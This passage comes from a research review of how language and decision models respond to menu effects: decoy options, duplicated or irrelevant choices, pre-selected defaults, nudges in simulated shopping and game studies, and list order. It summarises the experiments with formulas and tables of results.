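The same limitation applies to the largest recent experiment on product choice. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a choice between a standard and a premium version of a product. The experiment varied the story around the choice but kept the two options the same. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the story suggested pleasure, such as a treat after a small reward, as when it suggested a routine purchase. Neither using a larger model nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect.

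Although these are not menu effects, they make it unsafe to assume that newer models no longer show menu effects, or that models behave like people in every respect. In people, a story about pleasure should make price matter less and quality matter more. Sun and colleagues found both changes in only 26% of the combinations of model and story that they could analyse. The models' choices shifted in the same direction as people's, but mostly without the two changes that are supposed to cause the shift. A model might likewise show the human attraction effect for different reasons than people do, and then not show the compromise effect.

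A compromise test on current models would not be hard to run. Sun and colleagues created five versions of each of 100 products, with price and quality rising together, and showed the models two neighbouring versions at a time. Showing the versions in overlapping sets of three would reproduce the design of Simonson's calculator experiment.

Other recent work on decoys adds little. *A Study of Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models in Decision-Making Scenarios* (Goel, 2026) tested five biases, including the decoy effect, but only on gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built ABxLab to test shopping agents on realistic web pages, varying prices, ratings and psychological nudges.

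Economists have begun to build on the early findings. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models markets in which AI agents do the shopping, and includes decoys as one of four ways to exploit them. In support, it cites the 2023 experiment by Itzhak and colleagues and shifts of 20 to 30% in human choices. The human figure is well above both the average rise in the original decoy experiment and the shift in the wine data. Estimating what decoys cost the users of today's shopping agents would require measuring the effect on those agents.

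### Decoys among tools

An agent's action set can contain a decoy too. For example, one search tool might cover 100 databases and take six seconds, while another covers 60 and takes two. A third tool that covers 90 and takes seven seconds would be a decoy, because it is worse than the first in both respects but covers more than the second. A test would compare how often the agent calls the first tool rather than the second, with and without the third on the list. No such test seems to have been published.

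Two lines of work come close to testing for decoy effects. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), which is about choices between tools that do much the same job, mentions an experiment by Anand and Chattaraj that tests whether agents avoid a tool requiring an input they cannot supply. But a decoy affects the choice between the other options without being picked, so an agent could avoid the unusable tool every time and still be influenced by it. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) uses "distraction" for any change in an agent's selection after someone adds tools to the pool. That includes switching to one of the new tools, which may be a good choice.

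Decoy effects may be weaker when models choose between tools than when they choose between nurses in the hiring prompts, because most tools are described in prose, which tends to weaken the effect in people. A marketplace that lists each tool's price, speed and success rate in numbers would be much more like the hiring prompts.

A tool can be a decoy even if its attributes aren't given as numbers. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* distinguishes two definitions. The narrower one compares options attribute by attribute, while the broader one requires only that the decoy as a whole is clearly inferior to one option and not to another. An outdated version of a tool, listed beside its replacement, could easily meet the broader definition, because it is worse than the new version but may still do some things better than a rival provider's tool. Like the old CV in the database,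 it could lead a model to choose the newer version more often without anyone having planned it. A developer could check this by deleting the old version and counting the calls again.

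## What happens when options are duplicated or irrelevant ones added?

Listing an option twice, or adding one that hardly anyone would pick, should not change which of the other options is better. In the models researchers have tested, both usually shift the odds between the other options. One irrelevant option rarely changes the final choice, but adding five paraphrases of the same wrong answer cut one model's accuracy from 96% to 57%.

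### The red bus and the blue bus

Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take the red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus on the same route at the same times. Luce's rule gives each option a fixed strength, so it predicts that the commuter will now drive only a third of the time. But the new bus differs only in colour, which gives the commuter no reason to drive less. It would make more sense to keep driving half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this kind of objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and researchers on transport demand call it the red bus/blue bus problem.

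The blue bus is a clone, meaning a copy or paraphrase of an option already on the menu. Clones can do more damage when there are several of them. Suppose that a model gives the right option a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, and someone adds five exact copies of the wrong one. Under Luce's rule, each copy has the same strength as the original:

P(right) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 6 × 0.4) = 0.2

The six wrong options now have a probability of about 0.13 each, or 0.8 in total. A program that draws an option at random in proportion to these probabilities will be wrong 80% of the time instead of 40%, but one that always takes the most probable option will still be right, because 0.2 is more than 0.13. Adding exact copies lowers the right option's probability, but it cannot make a wrong option the most probable if the options' strengths stay the same.

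Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects gives a different result. In this theory, the chooser repeatedly picks an aspect at random and drops the options that lack it. Copies share every aspect with the original, so they are all kept or dropped together. The original and its copies split the original's 0.4 probability, at about 0.07 each, and the right option keeps its 0.6.

Splitting an option's probability among its copies protects the right option when the wrong one is duplicated, but causes problems when the right option is duplicated. If six versions of the right option share a probability of 0.6, each gets 0.1, and the wrong option, at 0.4, becomes the most probable item on the list. A program that picks the most probable item would have to add up the copies' probabilities first.

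### One added option in Jev

Rajput and colleagues tested which of these theories better describes Jev, a commercial decision model. Such a model takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, *Releasing the Inner Jev*, 2026). A developer might use one to route support tickets or to pick an agent's next tool.

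Rajput and colleagues pre-registered their October 2026 test, fixing their hypotheses, materials and analysis code before they took any measurements. They made 299,463 calls to Jev, for less than $7. Most of the texts were short requests, such as questions to a bank, and the options were labels for what the person wanted. For each text, they first offered only the right label and its strongest wrong rival, then added a third label. They measured shifts on the 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, where the first two labels had each received at least 5% in a preliminary run.

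Jev's answers vary slightly between identical calls, and this noise makes any shift look larger than it is. Rajput and colleagues therefore ran every menu twice and averaged the following quantity over the texts:

ΔL² − (n₃² + n₂²) / 2

Here ΔL is the change in log-odds when the third label is added, n₃ is the difference between two runs of the three-label menu, and n₂ is the same difference for the two-label menu. On average, noise adds the noise variances of both measurements to ΔL². The difference between two runs of one menu has twice that menu's noise variance, so subtracting half of n₃² + n₂² removes the added noise. The square root of the average corrected value is the typical size of the systematic shift. Without the correction, a true shift of 0.20 nats with noise of 0.15 nats would look like 0.25 nats.

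| Added label | Typical size of shift, in nats | Average shift toward the right label, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random, from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 |
| Similar to the right label | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 |

The sizes are for the two main datasets, and the averages are for a label added at the end of the list. Under Luce's rule, every figure would be zero. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which took at most 0.1% of the probability, moved the odds by more than the noise of 0.15 to 0.17 nats. The average effect of this label was much smaller than the typical size of its effect because it raised the right label's odds on some texts and lowered them on others. Someone who added an irrelevant option to steer Jev would therefore struggle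 to predict its effect on any one text.

Adding a label similar to the wrong one took probability mainly from the wrong label. This is the similarity effect mentioned earlier; an attraction effect would have shifted the odds toward the wrong label. Adding a label similar to the right one, however, did not detectably lower the right label's probability.

The paraphrase produced a result between the two theories, shown here as average shares on the texts used for this comparison.

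| | Right label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 66% | 34% | – |
| Luce's prediction | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Elimination by aspects | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Jev | 64% | 24% | 12% |

The right label lost almost none of its share, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the paraphrase received only a third of the pair's combined share instead of half. An uneven split is not surprising, since a paraphrase is not an exact copy. In a quarter of cases, Jev gave the paraphrase a higher probability than the original wording.

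Most of these shifts were too small to change the answer. Across all the banking texts, including those where one label was far ahead, adding a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice in 15% of cases, and adding the other labels changed it in 5 to 6%. The top choice changed between identical calls in about 1% of cases.

The shifts grew steadily as the list got longer. With unrelated labels as padding, the typical shift was 0.26 nats with four options, 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. In the longer lists, unrelated padding shifted the odds away from the right label on average. At 255 options, it lowered accuracy from 85% to 81%, although the added labels received only 7% of the probability. Padding that drew first on labels from the same set lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

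### What the shifts mean in probabilities

A shift of *s* nats multiplies the odds between two options by e^s. The table shows how a shift in either direction changes an option's share of the two options' combined probability.

| Shift, in nats | Odds change by a factor of | A share of 50% becomes | A share of 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.2 | 45% or 55% | 66% or 74% |
| 0.52 | 1.7 | 37% or 63% | 58% or 80% |
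| 1.02 | 2.8 | 27% or 73% | 46% or 87% |

If a program only picks the best option, a shift of 0.20 nats matters only in close cases. The shift matters more if the program compares the probability with a threshold, for example by letting an agent issue a refund only if "refund" gets at least 70%. A developer who sets that threshold with five options and later adds 30 more has in effect changed the rule for issuing refunds. Rajput and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities only within one list and setting thresholds again whenever the list changes.

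### Crowding and joint reading

An added option can affect the others in two ways. The first, crowding, happens through the softmax, the final step that turns a model's scores into probabilities. The new option takes some of the probability, but if the other options' scores stay fixed, so do the odds between them, as under Luce's rule.

Second, the scores themselves can change when a model reads all the options together, so the odds can move in any direction.

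Rajput and colleagues ran the same test on two small open models. Kev-4B, which scores every option separately, had shifts of only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered the right label's probability nearly as much as Luce's rule predicts. A version of Qwen3.5-4B that had all the options in its prompt had shifts of 0.70 to 1.10 nats. Jev's shifts were in between. Its design is not public, but softmax crowding alone cannot explain why options with almost no probability changed its odds.

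Agents built on language models also read their whole menu in one prompt, so the same influence can affect them, though one small model is a poor guide to how large the effect is. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about the importance of family. With "not at all important" on the list, a language model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%. Without it, the figures might be 75% and 15%, even though the missing answer had received hardly any probability. The odds of "very important" over "not very important" fall from 12:1 to 5:1, a shift of almost 0.9 nats in log-odds.

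Joint reading can also help the right answer. In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and R (2026) repeated the test on Laya, a small open decision model that reads its options jointly. Each doubling of the list raised the log-odds of the right option over a fixed rival by 0.24 to 2.07 nats. These figures describe raw scores, so they are not directly comparable with Jev's. The version of Laya with the largest shift divides its scores by 5 before the softmax, so a user would see a shift of about 0.4 nats per doubling.

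Khan and colleagues also gave Laya the right option paired separately with each wrong option. When they counted an answer as correct only if the right option won every pair, accuracy was within 5 points of that on the full list. However, the probabilities calculated from the pairs differed from those on the full list by 9 to 23 points on average. Pairs are therefore a reasonable guide to how often Laya will choose correctly from a longer list, but not to the probabilities it will assign.

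### Paraphrases that overtake the right answer

In November 2026, Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, tested what several clones do to the top choice. They added five paraphrases of one wrong option to each question. They also tried a correction that needs no training, which lowers the score of any option that has near-duplicates on the list:

adjusted score = z_i / T − ln c_i

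Here z_i is the option's original score and T is the temperature. The crowd size c_i counts the options that resemble option *i* in the model's internal representation. The option itself counts as 1, an exact copy adds another 1, a partial match adds less than 1, and anything below a similarity threshold adds nothing. For the six identical wrong options in the earlier example, c_i is 6. Subtracting ln 6 divides each one's strength by six, so the right option's probability returns to 0.6, as under elimination by aspects.

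The table shows the percentage of correct top choices, with 100 questions per test.

| Model and test | No clones | Five clones | Five clones, with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD, mixed requests | 96 | 57 | 74 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD, banking | 75 | 43 | 51 |
| Laya, mixed requests | 88 | 56 | 56 |
| Laya, banking | 93 | 69 | 69 |
| Jeva-4B, banking | 30 | 11 | 12 |

The discount recovered part of the loss in the Qwen model and almost none of it in Laya and Jeva. Ahmmed and Tuhin's explanation is that the Qwen model scores each option independently and is affected only by crowding at the softmax, whereas in Laya and Jeva the options also influence one another inside the network.

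Ahmmed and Tuhin's crowding explanation cannot be right for the Qwen model. Crowding lowers the right option's probability but doesn't change the ranking, so it cannot reduce the accuracy of the top choice from 96% to 57%. If the clones had still scored below the right option on questions the model answered correctly without them, as Ahmmed and Tuhin write, accuracy would have stayed at 96%. The discount's success is also evidence against their explanation, because lowering the clones' scores can correct an answer only if a clone had scored highest.

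Two other explanations are more plausible. The clones were paraphrases, so each could get a different score, and at least one of six wordings of a wrong answer is more likely to outscore the right answer than a single wording is. The Qwen model may also have read the options together rather than scoring each one independently, since the prompt format in the paper's appendix lists them together under letters. Repeating the test with exact copies would help separate the two explanations, because exact copies cannot change the top choice of a model that scores options independently.

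The evidence for joint reading is stronger in Laya. For a question about a credit card's interest rate and annual fee, Laya assigned a probability of 91% to the right label and 3% to "ATM locator". After Ahmmed and Tuhin added five paraphrases of "ATM locator", the right label fell to 17% and the original "ATM locator" label rose to 58%. Adding options raised the probability of an existing one, which violates regularity and cannot be explained by crowding.

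On 32 of the 100 mixed requests, Laya chose the right option before the clones were added and a wrong one afterwards. In 26 of these, the wrong option's lead was small enough for a full discount of ln 6, about 1.8 nats, to reverse it. The discount corrected none of them because joint reading had also made the right option resemble the clones, so the discount lowered its score too.

Ahmmed and Tuhin then stopped Laya's options from influencing one another inside the network and trained a small add-on to compensate. This raised accuracy with five clones from 56% to 74%, but lowered it from 88% to 78% when there were no clones. They avoided that drop by using the modified version only when two options had similar wording. On the banking test, however, the combined system improved accuracy with five clones only from 69% to 72%.

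### Scoring options one at a time

Asking about each option separately is a more direct way to stop options from influencing one another. Jev can answer many questions in one call, and Rajput and colleagues found that unrelated questions in the same call had no measurable effect on one another. They therefore replaced the choice question with one yes/no question per label and took the label with the highest probability of "yes".

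Asking a yes/no question about each label almost eliminated the shifts, which fell to 0.02 nats or less, but this method chose the right label 8.7 percentage points less often. With 128 options, its accuracy was 69%, compared with 85% for the ordinary choice question. Ties explain little of the gap. A more likely reason is that "yes" can be correct for two similar labels, while the choice question requires picking the one that fits better. Rajput and colleagues suggest using the choice question to pick an answer and the yes/no questions when scores must be comparable across lists.

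Scoring options separately does not have to reduce accuracy. Stekel (2026), in *Joint or Per-Option?*, trained small models to score options either jointly or separately, changing nothing else. After the same number of training steps, separate scoring was ahead by 5.8 points on an accuracy scale corrected for guessing. This advantage appeared only in models that started from a reranker, a model already trained to judge how well one text matches another; in other models, the two methods performed about equally. Separate scoring also needed 5 to 13 times as many passes through the model.

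Results for tools support the same conclusion. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, trained several versions of a 2-billion-parameter model. On choices between tools or functions, the best version that scored options jointly beat the best one that scored them separately by less than 3 points. Training made a much larger difference. On one tool benchmark, the untrained model was 35% accurate when asked separate yes/no questions, compared with 73 to 81% for the trained versions that scored options separately. Jev's 8.7 points may therefore reflect how TypeSafe, the company behind it, trained it to answer yes/no questions.

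Scoring each option separately fails when the correct ranking of two options depends on what else is on the menu. Suppose a user wants the tool with the median fee. If the fees are $2, $5 and $8, the right choice is the $5 tool. If a $1 tool replaces the $8 one, the right choice is the $2 tool. A model that scores each tool alone gives the $2 and $5 tools the same scores both times, so it must get at least one of the menus wrong. A request for the cheapest tool doesn't cause this problem, because the model can always give a lower fee a higher score.

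A model given the whole list may still use it poorly. After general training, Li and colleagues' joint model correctly answered only 36% of median-fee questions with unfamiliar numbers. Including such questions in the training data raised its accuracy to more than 80%.

Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, combine the two approaches in a method called Runoff. It scores every option separately, keeps the few leading ones, and then has the model compare only those, placing each in every position in turn. On five benchmarks, the separate first round did not lower Jev's average accuracy, which was 81.5% with Runoff and 80.6% without it. Options that miss the shortlist cannot affect the final comparison, which should limit the effect of irrelevant additions, although Huang and colleagues tested reordered options, not added ones. Runoff offers less protection against clones,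 because a strong wrong answer and its paraphrases can all reach the shortlist.

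## How strongly do defaults and suggestions pull?

In a simulated shop, agents kept a pre-selected product about nine times out of ten, when they would otherwise have picked each product half the time. Most of the models from 2026 that researchers have tested still follow defaults. Researchers have hardly tested decoys on models that recent. Following a default is not always a mistake, because some defaults are good choices.

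### A game with hidden prizes

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, gave 14 models a game that other researchers had designed for people. The player picks one of several baskets, which hold different numbers of prizes. A table has a row for each type of prize, with its value in points, and a column for each basket. Each cell gives the number of prizes of that type in that basket. The cells start hidden, and the player usually loses 2 points for revealing one. The models saw the table as text and used tool calls to reveal cells and choose baskets.

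Suppose a basket holds five prizes of one type, worth 23 points each, and four of another, worth 7 each. It scores 5 × 23 + 4 × 7 = 143 points, or 137 after the deduction for revealing three cells. Picking baskets at random scores 150 points on average, and the best strategy scores about 184.

In the default condition, the player can accept one basket before revealing anything. This default is always the basket with the most prizes in total, which is the best one if all prizes are worth the same but may not be otherwise. In the example, a basket with three 23-point prizes and eight 7-point prizes would be the default because it holds 11 prizes instead of nine, but it is worth only 125 points.

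People chose this basket in 51% of games when nobody pointed it out and in 88% when it was the default. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini chose the default every time. Five stronger reasoning models (GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 2.5) did not differ significantly from people.

Following the default improved scores because it was often a good choice. In an earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), people earned about 161 points without a default and 175 with one. The four models that always took it earned about 180, close to the best possible result. People turned the default down more often, but they accepted it at the start about as often when it was the best basket as when it was not. Their choices are therefore a useful comparison in this game, but they should not be treated as a standard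 of good play.

Suggestions are a better test of blind compliance because the game suggests a basket at random. The game also reveals one of that basket's cells for free, such as the eight A prizes in basket 6. This is useful information, but it is weaker evidence for the basket than it seems because the game always reveals the basket's highest number. An early suggestion comes at the start, while a late one adds an extra basket after the player has made a provisional choice.

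People took 35% of the early suggestions and 25% of the late ones. In the 2025 version, the eight models tested took between 62% and 99% of the early ones. In the 2026 results, many models took more of the late suggestions than people did (42 to 77%), but Gemini 2.5 Flash took 13% and o3 Mini 7%. Most models earned 137 to 166 points in these games, while people earned 171 to 174. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro again resembled people in both their choices and their earnings.

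A third condition, called highlighting, reduced the charge for revealing cells in one random row from 3 points to 1. This is a real discount, so it is not strictly a menu effect. Starting with the discounted row makes most sense if that row holds the most valuable prize. People started there 94% of the time when it did and 57% when it did not. Eight of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 86%, started there 83 to 100% of the time even when the most valuable prize was in another row.

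In the last condition, the game revealed six cells at the start. It selected three at random and the other three either at random, by how extreme their values were, or by using a mathematical model of human search to find the most useful cells. Cherep and colleagues call the last version an "optimal" nudge. People's average earnings rose from 163 points with random cells to 170 with extreme ones and 175 with optimal ones. GPT-5's rose from 172 to 177 and 180, while GPT-4o Mini's never exceeded 138. The stronger models could therefore use better information, so their responses to the other conditions were not necessarily mere compliance.

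### More reasoning in the basket game

Cherep and colleagues also varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. At minimal effort, GPT-5 took 99% of the defaults and 64% of the early suggestions. Both rates fell as effort increased. At medium effort, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all took the default less often than people did.

The results for highlighting were less consistent. When the cheap row was not the most valuable, more reasoning effort made GPT-5 less likely to start with it but Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely. Prompting models to think step by step or showing them examples of human play did not remove their sensitivity to any of the cues.

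In games with a default, GPT-5 also cost nearly 30 times as much at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium effort. Always accepting the default earned close to the maximum, so a user who paid for the extra reasoning may have gained little from it. The reasoning would be worth more if someone whose interests differed from the user's had chosen the default.

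### Pre-selected groceries

The basket game is abstract, and the strongest models tested in it date from 2025. Halimeh and colleagues tested newer models in a simulated online grocery store. They adapted the setup from *Who can be nudged?*, in which Ingendahl, Hummel and colleagues reported two experiments with a total of 1,561 people. Each agent operated a web browser and had to buy six items for a meal with friends: tomatoes, bananas, bread, coffee beans, milk and pasta. The shop offered two products of each kind, and the agent was told to select its "preferred product".

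The experiment used 3,600 agents, which made 21,600 choices. A third saw a neutral shop, a third saw one product of each kind already selected, and a third saw one product labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Half of the agents in each group had one set of products as targets and half had the other set, so any general preference for a product cancels out and the targets' expected share without a nudge is 50%. Half of the agents ran with reasoning off and half with high reasoning effort.

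Agents kept the pre-selected product in 92% of cases with reasoning off and 86% with high reasoning. The satisfaction label had a larger effect, and reasoning strengthened it. Agents chose the labeled product in 96% of cases with reasoning off and 98% with high reasoning. Averaged over the two settings, the default multiplied the odds of choosing the target by about 9 (2.2 nats in log-odds) and the label by 37 (3.6 nats).

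Models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table gives rounded estimates, in percent, first with reasoning off and then with high reasoning. Each company's larger flagship model comes first, followed by a smaller, faster one.

| Model | Kept the default | Followed the label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84 → 73 | 100 → 99 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89 → 88 | 91 → 99 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 → 48 | 98 → 98 |
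| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93 → 88 | 83 → 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 → 90 | 100 → 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 → 99 | 97 → 100 |

Making an option the default multiplied the odds of choosing it by 16 in small models and by 5 in flagships. The label had more influence on flagships, multiplying the odds by 108, compared with 18 in small models. Reasoning weakened the default's effect mainly in flagships and strengthened the label's effect mainly in small models. Flagships already followed the label almost every time, so they had little room to follow it more often.

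Halimeh and colleagues had not predicted these differences and treat them as tentative. The effect of reasoning on defaults varies especially widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash stopped responding to the default altogether and accounts for well over half of the combined drop in the default's effect across the six models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also a flagship, barely changed, so a developer cannot assume that a large model with high reasoning effort will ignore a pre-selected option.

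A follow-up, *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026), used a similar shop to test three decision models, which choose from a list without writing any text. One of them was Jev, the commercial model from the duplication experiments.

| Model | Kept the default | Followed the label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 99.9% | 82% |
| Decision-1 (Microsoft) | 97.5% | 75% |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 99.4% | 96% |

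Without a nudge, these models chose the target 47 to 49% of the time. In the earlier tests, adding an option typically shifted Jev's log-odds by 0.2 to 0.5 nats. The default shifted them by about 7 nats, but this figure is imprecise because Jev then chose the target almost 100% of the time.

All three decision models followed the default more than the label, whereas the language models, on average, followed the label more. Kaltenpoth and colleagues explain this with dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into fast, automatic thinking and slow, reflective thinking. On this account, defaults act on automatic thinking, while the label acts on reflection, which decision models do not do.

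A simpler explanation is that the default changes what the agent has to do. In the neutral shop, an agent must click on a product in every category before it can check out. If a product is already selected, the agent can go straight to the next category, and choosing the other product takes an extra step. A decision model that picks one click at a time may treat the category as finished. Requiring a confirming click for the pre-selected product could test this, because keeping it and changing it would then take equal work.

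### One default in four wordings

A default can also be a sentence in an agent's prompt, and its phrasing can matter a great deal. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, had seven models play one round of two four-player games in which the players' interests partly conflict.

In the extraction game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. If the group takes X tokens in total, each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025X, so every token taken makes the others worth less. The group earns most if each player takes 11 or 12. If each player maximises their own earnings given what the others take, they all end up taking about 18. In the contribution game, each player puts between 0 and 30 into a common account, and a fair share is 15. If the total reaches 60, all players keep their private savings.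 Otherwise, they lose 90% of them.

The prompt stated the default as the player's choice for the round, for example "Your extraction this round: 26." One of four sentences followed. To measure the default's effect, Montero-Porras and colleagues calculated its net pull:

net pull = P(d, with d as the default) − P(d, with no default)

Here P(d, …) is the probability that the model answers with the number d. In a made-up example, a model answers 26 with a probability of 0.04 when there is no default and 0.64 when 26 is pre-filled, so the net pull is 0.60. A net pull of 0 means the default made no difference. The probabilities came directly from the models' token probabilities with reasoning off, so the test covered only models whose token probabilities were available, which left out Claude and Gemini.

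The table shows the average net pull for each sentence, with D standing for the default number.

| Sentence after the default | Extraction game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "The value D has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "A value of D is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 |
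| "The system suggests D; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The third, most permissive sentence had the weakest pull in both games. In the extraction game it weakened every default tested, including 11, which is close to the best choice for the group. A developer who uses permissive wording to protect an agent from bad defaults would also weaken good ones.

Some models' answers depended heavily on the wording. When the default was 18, Llama 3.3 answered 18 with a probability of at least 99% under three of the sentences and 0% under the permissive one. When the default was 26, Qwen3.5-9B answered 26 with a probability of 27% after the first sentence, 90% after the second and 0% after the third. But wording had little effect on two other models' answers when the default was 26: GPT-5.1 answered 26 at least 92% of the time under every wording, and Llama 3.3 almost never did.

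The models differed at least as much as the wordings did, so the results do not establish Montero-Porras and colleagues' conclusion that wording matters more than which model is used. After the first sentence, the average pull in the contribution game was 0.00 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.97 for Llama 3.3, a much wider gap than between any two rows of the table. Pull also varied by game. GPT-5.4 had an average pull of 0.63 in the extraction game and 0.04 in the contribution game, while Llama 3.3 had 0.35 and 0.97. A test of one model with one sentence in one game is therefore a poor guide to what that model will do elsewhere.

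The experiment also compared the full range of 31 numbers with a menu of only 0, 15 and 30, and the default pulled less strongly on the shorter menu. Montero-Porras and colleagues suggest that each of the three actions is easier to justify, which leaves less reason to move to the default. Part of the difference could be arithmetic. If a model without a default is equally likely to choose any action, each one starts at 3% on the long menu and 33% on the short one, so the largest possible net pull is 0.97 on the long menu and 0.67 on the short one. A default that multiplied the odds of its own number by 100 on both menus would have a net pull of 0.74 with 31 actions and 0.65 with three, although the shift in log-odds would be the same.

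Defaults pulled harder when they differed from the model's favourite among the tested numbers than when they matched it (0.58 compared with 0.25 in the extraction game). The same limit affects this comparison, because a favourite often has a high probability already, which leaves less for a default to add.

In matching extraction games, models responded more strongly than people to a low default but less strongly to a high one. A default of 11 lowered average first-round extraction by 5.5 tokens for models and 1.5 for people, while a default of 23 raised it by 3.3 tokens for models and 5.4 for people.

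### Error, obedience or inference?

A model could follow a default because it treats the default as evidence, because it reads it as an instruction, or for no good reason. The three studies provide some support for each explanation.

Inference fits the basket game best. In the 2025 version, the instructions called the default the "recommended basket" and explained that it pays the most when all prizes are worth the same. A model that accepted it was following advice with a stated reason, and the advice was good. Inference also fits the satisfaction label in the grocery store. If the label is true, it is relevant to the choice, and an agent with no other information about the user's tastes has good reason to use it. (Whether an agent should believe a seller's label is a separate problem.)

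The effects of reasoning support the same conclusion. In the grocery store, reasoning made agents rely less on a default that came without a reason and slightly more on a label that stated a fact. In the basket game, it made them less likely to take random suggestions. An agent that used reasoning to judge the value of each cue would show this pattern. Halimeh and colleagues prefer the dual-process explanation, in which reflection overrides the automatic pull of a default. Even in people, that explanation fits some evidence on defaults poorly. *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?* (van Gestel, Adriaanse and de Ridder, 2021) reports two studies in which deliberating did not weaken the default effect and an extra mental task did not change its size.

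Even a cue that carries little weight can produce a high share. The human study used grocery products that shoppers liked about equally. If an agent otherwise sees two products as equal and always takes the one that seems more likely to be better, the slightest hint will produce a share of 100%. The user then loses almost nothing when the agent keeps the default. The same agent might drop the default if the other product were 10 cents cheaper.

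Obedience could explain part of the results in the two games. "Your extraction this round: 26" reads like a decision someone has already made, and the system prompt told the models to abide by the instructions. The drop under permissive wording is consistent with the models having treated the default as a mild order. Cherep and colleagues raise a related concern that models too readily treat signals from their surroundings as instructions. They distinguish this from sycophancy, in which a model gives too much weight to the user's opinions.

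But if obedience were the main cause, "The system suggests" should have had the strongest pull in both games, since it is the only sentence that names a source. It tied for first in the extraction game and came third in the contribution game. The sentences also differ in ways other than how much permission they give. The last two tell the model to pick the number it prefers, while the first two only say that it may change the default. The first is the only one that does not repeat the number.

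The clearest sign of error is that GPT-5.4 responded very differently to two sentences that mean nearly the same thing. It answered 26 with a probability of 27% when told that 26 was "pre-selected" and could be changed, but 88% when told that 26 was "pre-filled" and could be kept or replaced. Neither sentence gives a reason to think that 26 is a good choice, and neither orders the model to choose it. If the model had been making a sound inference or obeying consistently, the two results should have been similar.

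A model that moves from 18 to 26 tokens because of the default harms itself as well as the other players. If the other three take 18 each, a player who takes 18 earns 18 × 0.5 = 9 points, while one who takes 26 earns 26 × 0.3 = 7.8. Taking 26 also lowers the group's total from 36 to 24.

An agent could avoid such mistakes by ignoring every default, but it would also lose the gains in the basket game. A filter can't simply remove these cues either. Cherep told Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, that developers may be able to detect and remove attacks, but nudges are part of everyday life and will always exist.

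None of the three studies varied only the source of the default, such as the user's employer or a coin toss. That would be the most direct way to separate inference from the other two explanations. Raising the price of the pre-selected product in small steps would show how much extra of the user's money an agent will spend before it switches to another product.

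## How much do the order and length of a list matter?

Order matters most when the options are close in value. In one experiment, position never determined the choice when one option was better in every respect, but it determined 42% of choices between options of roughly equal value. Longer lists make even recent models less accurate, and agents that receive offers one at a time usually accept the first.

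### Place, label or early stopping

Suppose a model keeps choosing option A, which is always at the top of the list. It may favour the top position or the letter "A". If it receives its options one at a time, it may also be accepting the first one that is good enough, without waiting for the rest. We can't distinguish these habits by counting answers, but they need different remedies. Changing the labels does not correct a preference for the top position, and changing the labels or the order does not make an agent wait for more options.

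In *PageRecall* (2026), a system that answers questions about research papers chose D, the last option, for 22 of 50 multiple-choice questions, about twice as often as expected. Its developers could not tell from one ordering whether it favoured the letter D or the last position. Lettering the list backwards, from D to A, would distinguish the two, because a model that favours the letter would choose the first option more often, while one that favours the last position would choose A more often.

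Researchers disagree about whether an option's letter or its position biases models more. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues traced the bias mainly to the letters. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that the bias on legal questions was "positional first and token-dependent second". *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, treats the size of the bias as well established and its direction as disputed, and notes that it differs from model to model.

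### When position decides the choice

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and the model answered A or B. Each pair appeared twice, with the order reversed the second time. A model that chooses by content changes its letter after the swap, while one that chooses by position gives the same letter both times. Because A always came first, this mirrored-menu design measures the combined effect of position and label.

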